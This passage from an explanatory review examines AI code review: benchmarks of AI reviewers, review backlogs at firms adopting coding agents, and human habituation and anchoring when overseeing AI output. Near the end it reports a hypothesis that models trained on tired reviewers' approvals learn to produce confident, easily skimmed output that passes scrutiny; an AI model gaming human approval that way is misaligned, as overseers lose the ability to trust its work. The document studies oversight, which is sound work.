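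Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from known bugs in SWE-bench instead of from comments. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers. The best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, with instructions to criticise and revise their own reviews. Across 174 cases, they found about a third of all defects, and 45.8% and 48.8% of the severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would have been happy with it and would hardly have noticed the defects it missed.

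Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what gets merged. But finding one third of the defects is more impressive than it sounds, because the projects had merged all of these pull requests and anyone who reviewed them at the time had missed the defect. c-CRAB contains only problems that people caught, while CR-Bench contains only problems they missed. Neither can show whether people or AI reviewers find more problems overall, but together they suggest that each finds problems the other misses.

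Both benchmarks have weaknesses that could bias the results in either direction. In CR-Bench, an LLM selected the defects that a reviewer could detect from the code, and other LLMs decided whether a comment had identified them. Many of the cases come from popular projects such as Django, so the models may have seen the later fixes during training. The four named models in CR-Bench are no longer among the best, and newer ones may well find more defects.

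### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer's value depends on its recall on the defects that the author model leaves in the code, so its average recall is a poor guide. Suppose that author and reviewer each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the 20% that the author left behind, and 4% escape. If the reviewer misses half of what the author missed, 10% escape. If they miss exactly the same defects, the review catches nothing and the full 20% escape.

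Some overlap is likely. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that models from the same family share their design, training data and training rewards. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer also has only the code to go by. In the address example, the code under review doesn't show that old invoices must keep their addresses, so switching to another company's model would not help.

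In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model did two reviews, 52.2% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with between 37% and 46% when different models did the reviews. Together, two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of all the planted errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%.

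This supports the idea of shared blind spots, but only weakly. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment measured how much two reviewers overlap and did not test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. It had a single author, who excluded one set of reviews because he or she could not confirm where the records came from.

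In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming problems, then review its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected program.

| Writer | Wrong before review | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
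| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failures, so a model can correct many of its own mistakes. Claude fixed somewhat more of GPT-5.5's failures, as expected from a different and stronger model. But when Claude had written the code, GPT-5.5 fixed no more failures than Claude did, and it broke 13 solutions that had worked. Claude's ten failures were presumably on the hardest problems, and both models fail on hard problems even if their training has nothing in common.

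A different reviewer is therefore useful mainly if it is also a good one. The tasks were self-contained competition problems, and the reviewer also saw the full description of what the program should do. Ordinary pull requests seldom include such a description, so the author and reviewer may miss more of the same errors.

Many teams nevertheless let agents check their own work. Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that LeadDev, a community for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells separate AI reviewers and so benefits if self-review looks like a common problem. However, Zhong and colleagues also found that the agent was reviewing its own code in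 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code.

A separate review tool may run on the same model that wrote the code. Atlassian's reviewer, for example, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a team that wrote its code with Claude would also have had Claude reviewing it.

According to Kerner, 82% of respondents in the survey said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flagged lines catches false alarms, but somebody has to read the unflagged lines to find what the AI reviewer missed.

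## Can human reviewers keep up with AI-written code?

Human reviewers need time to read what the AI reviewer did not flag, and coding agents give them more to read. Whether they can keep up depends on how much spare time they had before the extra code arrived. A team that was already busy can fall far behind after a small increase in pull requests.

### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

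Suppose the online shop has one reviewer who can get through ten pull requests a day on average, and her colleagues submit eight. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time between submitting a pull request and the end of its review is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 10 pull requests a day and 8 arrive, each stays open for an average of 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. If the developers start using a coding agent and submit 9.5 a day, the average becomes 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two days. Submissions have risen by 19%, but the delay has quadrupled, and the average number of open pull requests has gone from 4 to 19. At ten or more submissions a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

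The delay arises because pull requests come in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. If they arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a day, nobody would have to wait for the reviewer, even at 9.5 a day. A reviewer with time to spare clears a busy morning's backlog by the afternoon, but one with hardly any is still working through it days later. She can't use a quiet hour to get ahead, because there is nothing to review yet.

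The model assumes that pull requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate, and that a single reviewer takes them in order. Review times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. No real team works quite like this, so the numbers are only an illustration. If AI-written changes are harder to review, and the reviewer's capacity drops from 10 to 8.5 a day while submissions stay at eight, the delay also rises to two days by the same formula.

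Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer never skims or skips anything. Real reviewers can do both, which shortens the queue even though they have not kept up. Waiting times therefore need to be read together with some measure of how much reviewing people did.

### Longer reviews at 655 firms

The largest study of waiting times is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. The paper has several versions with different samples. The newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

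Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of coding agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, the second shows how the first would have developed without agents between those months. Whatever affected both firms in that period cancels out. As with the projects that adopted Cursor, this only works if the two would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend a good deal on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots, which plausibly has little to do with how fast it is growing. The comparison would mislead if firms tended to buy agents just when they expected a burst of work.

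Woodruff gives these estimates for the period after a firm adopts agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

An issue is a recorded task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and it counts as resolved once the work is in the product customers use. The 13.7% increase is much smaller than the increase in code, and it is only borderline statistically significant, so the true effect on finished work may be close to zero.

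Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while the labour they spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and each review took 58.5% longer, so review labour would have more than doubled if reviewers had been working for the whole of each review. Some of the extra review time was therefore probably spent with the author and reviewer waiting for each other.

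Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Together with the longer reviews and additional comments, this suggests that reviewers at these firms were catching many of the problems that came with the extra code. Woodruff had claimed in an essay two days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

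Woodruff has two reservations about this good news. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages, on which the paper has no data. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes. The company then began requiring a senior colleague's approval for such code.

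Firms could hire more reviewers, but new hires don't help much at first. According to Woodruff, reviewers in the data overwhelmingly review code they already know.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing it, and the gains from AI shrink along the way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with records of their AI use. It compared changes in AI users' work with changes in the work of similar developers. The cumulative increase in commits, which are saved changes to the code, was 40% with the first generation of tools (autocomplete), 140% with the second (interactive agents that work alongside a developer) and 180% with the third (autonomous agents).

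Commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases only 30%. The researchers also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning that AI speeds up some steps while the steps that still depend on people hold back the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is fairly close to zero, where the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

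A standard formula for production with two inputs gives a feel for that number. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, output is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI speeds up and H is the work that people still do. Both start at 1, so output is 1 as well. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an invention for this example, but the ceiling exists with any weights as long as the elasticity is below one. The only way past it is to increase H, or to have AI take over some of the work that H stands for.

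These results don't show how much of the delay is due to review. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and many GitHub projects belong to one person with no reviewer. More commits also don't necessarily mean more work, since an agent may save its changes more often than a person would. But the drop from code to finished work looks much like the one in the separate data from the 655 firms.

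### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so if such a target was achievable anywhere, it should have been achievable there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its lead author, Hao He, also led the study of Cursor in open-source projects.

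The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself changed little. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate of the total gain from AI is about 46%, which is less than the full increase because part of the increase reflects company-wide changes in those months.

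The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

At this company, the reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He et al. also found that the share with a written comment from a human reviewer, not just a silent approval, fell from about 39% to 21%.

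Percentages hide how much work people were doing, because the total was growing so quickly. Applied to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 that the company had in their place by April 2026, the shares come to roughly this:

| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
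| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so they had not given up on reviewing, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because the records look the same whether a colleague read a two-character fix carefully and had nothing to say or approved 400 lines without opening them.

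Quality did not collapse, and the share of pull requests meant to undo an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging, these authors opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. Because the two increases were similar, the authors appear to have been busier in general, and hardly more occupied with repairs.

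The researchers estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's bug tracker, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Their measures also miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to change.

This company's reviewers responded differently from those in Chen and Stratton's data, where reviews became longer and had more comments. The size of the increase may explain the difference. A firm with 36% more pull requests can let them wait longer and move some people from coding to review. With three times as many, the queue would keep growing unless the firm found far more review time or let some changes through unreviewed. The company's target may also have contributed, since it counted only merged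 pull requests.

The two sets of results agree about the changes that people did review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as created by AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework probably didn't cause the delay. However, the label wasn't assigned at random, and developers may have given AI the kind of task that takes longer to review.

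### What the extra work is like

Activity records show that reviews take longer, but not what reviewers find difficult. To find out, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large software company, then ran a survey there that drew 2,590 usable responses. Most of the interviewees were among the busiest reviewers in two large codebases. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, at least twice the median of about three hours that Dorner and colleagues found at other companies.

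In the survey, 3.4 times as many developers agreed as disagreed that it was hard to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder and 22% easier. The survey also asked how often particular problems came up and whether they had become more or less frequent:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
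|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Between 638 and 905 people answered each question about frequency, and between 242 and 317 answered each question about change. All six problems had become significantly more common.

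Developers complained most often about the size of changes. To judge a large change, the reviewer has to work out how its parts fit together and what they affect elsewhere, and agents produce large changes with little effort. Developers also felt pressure to hurry, both from colleagues with work waiting and from management. One said people "want an approval, they don't want a review." Another complained that managers assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and don't allow time to review the result, and a third mentioned being expected to merge three pull requests a week.

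Subtly incorrect code looks finished, as the function that deleted addresses did. One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail program. The fix worked but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. The survey doesn't prove that AI makes such mistakes more often than people do, because a reviewer who sees twice as many changes will come across more subtle errors even if the error rate is the same.

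Asking the author about a change, as reviewers at Microsoft did in 2013, doesn't always help any more. One reviewer reported being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." The missing quality is author stewardship, which means that authors read, understand and can defend their changes. Without it, the reviewer has to work out the reasons for a change alone. Another interviewee spent a long time coaching an agent through the change's author, who relayed the comments and the agent's answers, but the agent still couldn't do the job properly.

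Reviewers also used to save time by looking less closely at the work of an experienced colleague whose code usually worked. If they can't tell how much of a change she wrote or read herself, her record is a poor guide to whether it works. One developer now feels obliged to check every pull request "as if an intern has written the code."

Reviewers now handle some design questions that used to be settled before coding. In the survey, 44% said authors discuss design with them in advance less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees said AI makes it so quick to build a first version that people try out an idea instead of discussing it. This can be a sensible way to work. One engineering manager wants his team to treat the design document as the important part of a pull request and have colleagues review it together with the code. But a colleague who thinks the shop should never delete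 addresses can then say so only after an agent has written the function and its tests. In the survey, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

Of the 322 people surveyed, 56% said they felt more drained by code review than before AI, while 24% said they did not. More than half (53%) also said they had less patience and focus for it. Tired reviewers may miss more problems, and a count of completed reviews won't show this.

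### Where the interviews and the survey disagree

The interviews were more negative than the survey. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that the same mistakes kept recurring, that code authors ignored their comments and that some showed little respect for reviewers' time. For each of these problems, more survey respondents reported a decrease than an increase. For repeated mistakes, 32% saw fewer and 24% saw more.

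Interviewees and survey respondents also disagreed about the descriptions that accompany a change. Interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions leave out why somebody made the change, but 47% of survey respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less common, and 20% said they had become more common. Interviewees also criticised AI-written tests for checking nothing important. In the survey, 34% saw more changes without evidence of adequate testing, and 34% saw fewer.

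Both could be right. The interviewees were mostly senior developers with unusually heavy review loads, and one of their two codebases contains a lot of old code, which gives AI more trouble. The survey reached ordinary reviewers, who may see fewer bad cases. AI may also have increased the number of changes that have any description or tests. A developer who used to write "fix bug" now submits three paragraphs. An average reviewer may welcome them, while an expert notices that the reason for the change is still missing.

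The survey is better evidence than the interviews of how common a problem is, but weaker evidence of how it arises. Only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and those who were annoyed about code review may have been the most willing to respond. The questions about change asked respondents to remember how things were before AI, which for some was several years ago. All the respondents worked for the same company.

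### Does AI review lighten the load?

Newman and colleagues found that using AI in code review, the obvious remedy if people can't keep up, was not linked to less difficulty with the volume. This held for all four of their measures: whether respondents had ever reviewed with AI, how often they did so, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on the changes they review, and how often they saw them. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

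The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI because they are overwhelmed, so the greater difficulty that AI users report doesn't show that AI review adds to their load. One developer built his own review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. If the busiest people adopt the tool, they can still report more difficulty than the rest even if it helps every one of them. The comparison group was also small, since 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Only an experiment that gave the tool to some reviewers and not to others could settle how it affects their workload.

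Among users, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But delays can grow even when reviewers work faster. If AI raises a reviewer's capacity from 10 pull requests a day to 12, but coding agents raise submissions from 8 a day to 11.5, the average delay in the simple queue increases from half a day to two days.

AI review also creates work. Of those who dealt with AI-generated comments on pull requests, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. At least half the time, 53% found AI comments too wordy or complex, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify. Some interviewees avoided running an AI reviewer on a colleague's change because they would then have to check all its output.

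### What faster review would be worth

The incentive to speed up review is large. Woodruff reports projections of software output to 2031 from Chen and Stratton's model. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year projections about AI are unreliable, but a manager who sees the difference between these two will still question how long review takes.

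Woodruff points out that a firm can shorten approval times either by making changes smaller and giving reviewers better tools for understanding them, or by letting more changes through without anyone understanding them. Approval times alone don't show which has happened.

The company with the doubling target had this problem. As its volume of code grew in 2025, the slowest tenth of its merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That cutoff fell again in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had written a comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time improved because fewer changes were getting written comments from a person.

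## Do people review less carefully when AI is involved?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still become careless when AI writes or reviews the code. In a controlled experiment, reviewers who started from an AI review mostly focused on the code it flagged. In open-source projects, people approve more AI-written changes as they gain experience with them, though this may be justified.

### A worry from the control room

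Engineers had this problem long before LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave a person to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. But according to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop checking a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

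Another irony is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly to code review, because a reviewer always has something to read and can usually take an hour over it without causing harm. But someone who has approved a long run of sound changes is in much the same position as the operator of a reliable plant, and can approve the next one as absent-mindedly as the operator fills in the log.

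### Three ways to overlook a mistake

Habituation means people pay less attention to something after encountering it many times without bad consequences. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgment even when it is wrong. Anchoring means the first information people receive pulls their later judgment towards it, so a reviewer who reads an AI review first may look mainly at the lines it mentions.

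Habituation, automation bias or anchoring could lead a reviewer to approve the online shop's function for deleting customers' addresses without checking how it affects old invoices. With habituation, she may skim the function because the agent's last 40 changes were fine. With automation bias, she may wonder about old invoices but drop the thought after reading in the AI review that the change is safe. With anchoring, she may read a correct comment in the AI review that the function doesn't check whether the address exists, discuss that, and never think about invoices.

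Habituation, automation bias and anchoring each require different evidence. Habituation should get worse as a person reviews more changes. A test of automation bias has to include wrong advice. Anchoring can happen on the first day, even when the advice is entirely correct.

### Approvals rise with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in the records of open-source projects. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These people had written 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups, from earliest to latest:

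| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the whole first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same.

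The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a change spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a growing backlog, with reviewers spending less time on each change once they got to it.

Agents improved during 2025, so approvals might have risen because the later changes were better. To test this, the researchers built a statistical model for each reviewer that predicts approval from the date and the number of agent changes the person had already reviewed. These two effects can be separated because people review in bursts. A reviewer might gain a lot of experience by reviewing 30 changes in a week, while the agents stay the same, and then take two months off while the agents improve. Among the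 343 reviewers for whom the model worked, more experience was associated with more approvals for 65%, and the date made almost no difference on average.

This is evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive. Half of the 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the effect of experience from that of date. For anyone who reviews at a steady pace, experience and date also rise together, so the model can't separate their effects.

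Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all changes. However, the comparison doesn't follow the same reviewers over time, since only 26 had reviewed enough agent changes both early and late in the year. The projects may also have started giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones for people, which would raise the agents' approval rate relative to people's even if reviewers hadn't changed. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but size isn't a reliable measure of difficulty.

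### Carelessness or earned trust?

Reviewers may instead have learned which agents deserve trust. If so, their approval rates should rise only for good agents. Yu and colleagues checked this among people who had reviewed the work of several agents. Approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for OpenAI's Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. These similar increases suggest that something about the reviewers had changed. The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but that figure is based on only ten reviewers.

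This check can't rule out that the trust was earned, because all the agents received updates that year. If they all improved, a rational reviewer would approve more of each agent's work. Reviewers may also have become better at instructing agents.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation over trust as the explanation, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that trust alone would lead people to approve more but inspect just as closely. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since even a careful reviewer would find less to comment on.

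Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code or how many defects escaped review, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had really improved. Suppose 20 of an agent's first 100 changes contain a serious defect and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so eight escape. Later she skims and catches only 20%. If the agent has improved and only five changes in 100 are defective, four defects escape, fewer than before despite her skimming. If 20 are still defective, 16 escape. Her approvals rise in both cases, so they can't show whether more defects are escaping.

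### Planting a dangerous command

Researchers can count missed errors if they plant the errors themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test, though it concerned permission prompts and not code review. By default, a coding agent like Claude Code used to ask the developer before it ran a command on their computer. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

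The decline looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest. Five in six testers let the command through at the start, so habituation cannot explain most of the failure. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check.

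Developers in another study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), also said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

Developers who approve a coding agent's permission prompts with little scrutiny may still review its code carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look. These are self-reports, so the developers may review code less carefully than they believe.

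### Looking where the AI review points

The evidence for anchoring is more direct, and comes from an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to outright bugs. Then 29 developers, all but one of them professionals, wrote 72 reviews. They started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a ChatGPT review, and the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told participants it was generated automatically.

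| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Simulated perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

ChatGPT's review contained 42% of the planted problems on average. It missed, for example, a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Developers working alone found half of the planted problems. If developers who were given ChatGPT's review had also found half of the problems it missed, they would have ended up with about 71%. They ended up with 50%, only 8 percentage points more than the review contained.

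Anchoring may not fully explain this shortfall, because the problems ChatGPT missed could also have been the ones that people find hardest. But judging by their comments, developers who worked alone looked at many different parts of a program, while those given a ready-made review mostly looked near the lines it mentioned. A second reviewer who looks in the same places as the first adds less, as happens when AI reviewers share blind spots.

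Directing reviewers' attention can also help. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The main risk is that reviewers will miss problems the comments don't mention.

The experiment provides less evidence about automation bias because the researchers did not count how many false comments survived. Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised, whereas developers in the study by Lin and colleagues accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's comments. The higher rate may not reflect deference, because reviewers who keep a comment leave the work to someone else, while authors who accept one have to change the code. Many of ChatGPT's points may also have been valid, if minor. Two outside developers rated its additional findings as less severe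 than the planted problems.

Starting from a review didn't save time, even when the review was perfect, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that AI reviews slow people down. The result on planted problems is also imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly half to roughly double the odds of finding a problem. Tufano and colleagues say the study may have been too small.

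The experiment is also old. It used ChatGPT with GPT-4, which received little more than the program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review. Current AI reviewers find more problems and have more information about the codebase, so their reviews are closer to the perfect review in the last column. Yet in October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still presented this experiment as the evidence on how AI reviews affect the people who read them. A better AI reviewer would miss less, but the people using it might also look less at the remaining lines. Only a new experiment could show which effect is larger.

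### Do people start out trusting AI-written code?

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found that people do not read code less carefully when they believe AI wrote it, as they would if they simply trusted machines. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as LLM-generated for some participants and not for others.

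Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, with the largest increase, about 60%, in a complex 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements didn't change, so they were not reading in finer detail, although many said they had been more thorough. Fourteen participants used the request quoted in the label to review the code, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the two.

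The experiment measured participants' attention, not whether they found the planted faults. It lasted only an hour, so it can't show how people review after seeing many such changes. But it fits the figures for January 2025, when open-source reviewers were still approving agents' changes less often than people's. Reviewers may start out suspicious and relax later, in which case a short experiment would observe them at their most careful.

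Review records give clearer evidence that people review differently when AI is involved than that they review less carefully. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular open-source projects. This does not by itself show neglect, because in a comparison with human-written changes in the same projects, 71.1% of the agents' pull requests received some review, against 65.5% of people's. A person took part in the discussion of about 30% of each.

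But among the reviewed pull requests, people alone had reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones and only 8.1% of the agents'. When people commented on agents' changes, 25.9% of their comments told an agent to do something, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading carefully, as when they notice the problem with invoices and tell the agent to archive the address instead, or may just see a failed test and type "fix this" without reading anything.

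Duma and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reviews, and they counted a silent approval as no review. They warn against taking their results as definitive evidence of reduced oversight. Yu and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. Some evidence also suggests extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that in the conversations Zhong and colleagues studied, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

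### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further than these studies and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can follow and keep asking for approval, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they work through fewer problems themselves, they lose the skill to notice when a shortcut fails. Companies may then treat reviewers' approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them. Those models would learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

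The evidence for these steps is uneven. Developers do describe taking shortcuts. For the loss of skill, the paper relies largely on self-reports and evidence from other kinds of work, and brief inattention is different from a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. The loop should also be weaker where companies train coding models on automatic tests, because fatigue doesn't affect the results of those tests.

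One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support to the objection. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, in which people stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. However, people can intervene only when they notice a problem, and the records don't show how much they missed.

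Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations from the agent would not be enough, because an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgment. One of their proposals is that people record their own view before they see the agent's. Tufano and colleagues likewise advise reviewers to read the code before the AI review, which they expect to catch more problems but not to save time.

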